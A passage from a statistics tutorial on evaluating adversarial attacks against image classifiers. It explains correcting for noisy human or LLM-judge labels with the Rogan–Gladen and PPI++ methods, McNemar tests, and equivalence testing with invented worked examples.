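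A judge that is equally accurate on both sets can still produce a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

If sensitivity (S) and the false-positive rate (F) are the same in both sets, labelling errors can't create an excess, but they do shrink a real one. With S at 95% and F at 5%, a true excess of 14 points would appear as 12.6.

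A team that knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (r − F) / (S − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models. Suppose the observed rates in the invented example are 52% for the adversarial images and 38% for the controls, with the labelling error rates above. The corrected rates are (52 − 20) / 75 = 42.7% for the adversarial images and (38 − 5) / 90 = 36.7% for the controls, so the excess falls from 14 percentage points to 6.

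The team must estimate S and F separately for each set. If it applied the controls' error rates to both sets, the corrected excess would be 14 / 0.90 = 15.6 points, further from 6 than the uncorrected figure. Fiedler (2026) found a more serious case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, when comparing two language models on biology questions. The automated judges were much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's, and applying the same correction to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

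The team can estimate the labelling error rates by having careful labellers check a random sample from each set, including images recorded as correct. The sample has to be fairly large. If the team estimated the 20% false-positive rate from 100 adversarial images that the classifier truly got right, the standard error would be 4 points. That alone would make the corrected adversarial rate uncertain by about 6 points either way, as much as the entire corrected excess.

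The correction also becomes less stable as S and F get closer, because it divides by their difference. In Fiedler's simulations, the PPI++ method was more stable. It starts with the failure rate in the carefully checked sample, then adjusts that rate according to how the ordinary labels differ between that sample and the full set. It also needs a checked sample from each set.

### Showing that a difference is small

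Suppose another team tests 100 pairs. Only the adversarial image fails in 14 pairs, and only the control fails in 10. The excess is 4 points, and McNemar's statistic is 4² / 24 = 0.67, far below 3.84. The 95% interval runs from −6 to 14 points, so the search may have had no effect, or it may have produced an excess as large as the one in the original example.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that standard tests can't show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can test whether it is too small to matter.

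To show that the excess is small, the team chooses an equivalence margin, such as 5 points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests. One assumes that the true excess is at least 5 points, and the other that it is −5 points or lower. If both tests reject their assumptions at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the excess lies within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5 points gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

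Lakens describes four possible outcomes when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Pairs | Only adversarial fails | Only control fails | Excess | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 120 | 50 | 14 points | 9.0 to 19.0 | 9.8 to 18.2 | Different, not equivalent |
| 100 | 14 | 10 | 4 points | −5.6 to 13.6 | −4.0 to 12.0 | Undetermined |
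| 2,000 | 250 | 230 | 1 point | −1.1 to 3.1 | −0.8 to 2.8 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| 20,000 | 2,600 | 2,200 | 2 points | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1.4 to 2.6 | Different, but too small to matter |

Equivalence tests need slightly more data than tests for a difference. If 34% of pairs disagree and the true excess is zero, the team needs about 1,165 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the excess is within 5 points.

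The team should set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result is "equivalent" with a wide enough margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by 3 points, for example, its developers might decide that an attack with an excess below 3 points isn't worth defending against. Without such a basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough data to detect. But this gives small studies wide margins, so their claims of equivalence mean less.

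It also helps to run the same test on two control sets that differ only in their random seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* makes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model. If the two control sets' results differ by more than the margin, either there are too few images or the procedure is faulty.

Careless labelling makes an equivalence test easier to pass, because labelling errors shrink the measured excess when their rates are the same in both sets. With a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, a true excess of 8 points would appear as 4. A large enough test would then wrongly show that the excess is within the 5-point margin. The team should therefore compare the margin with the corrected excess and include the uncertainty of the correction in the interval.
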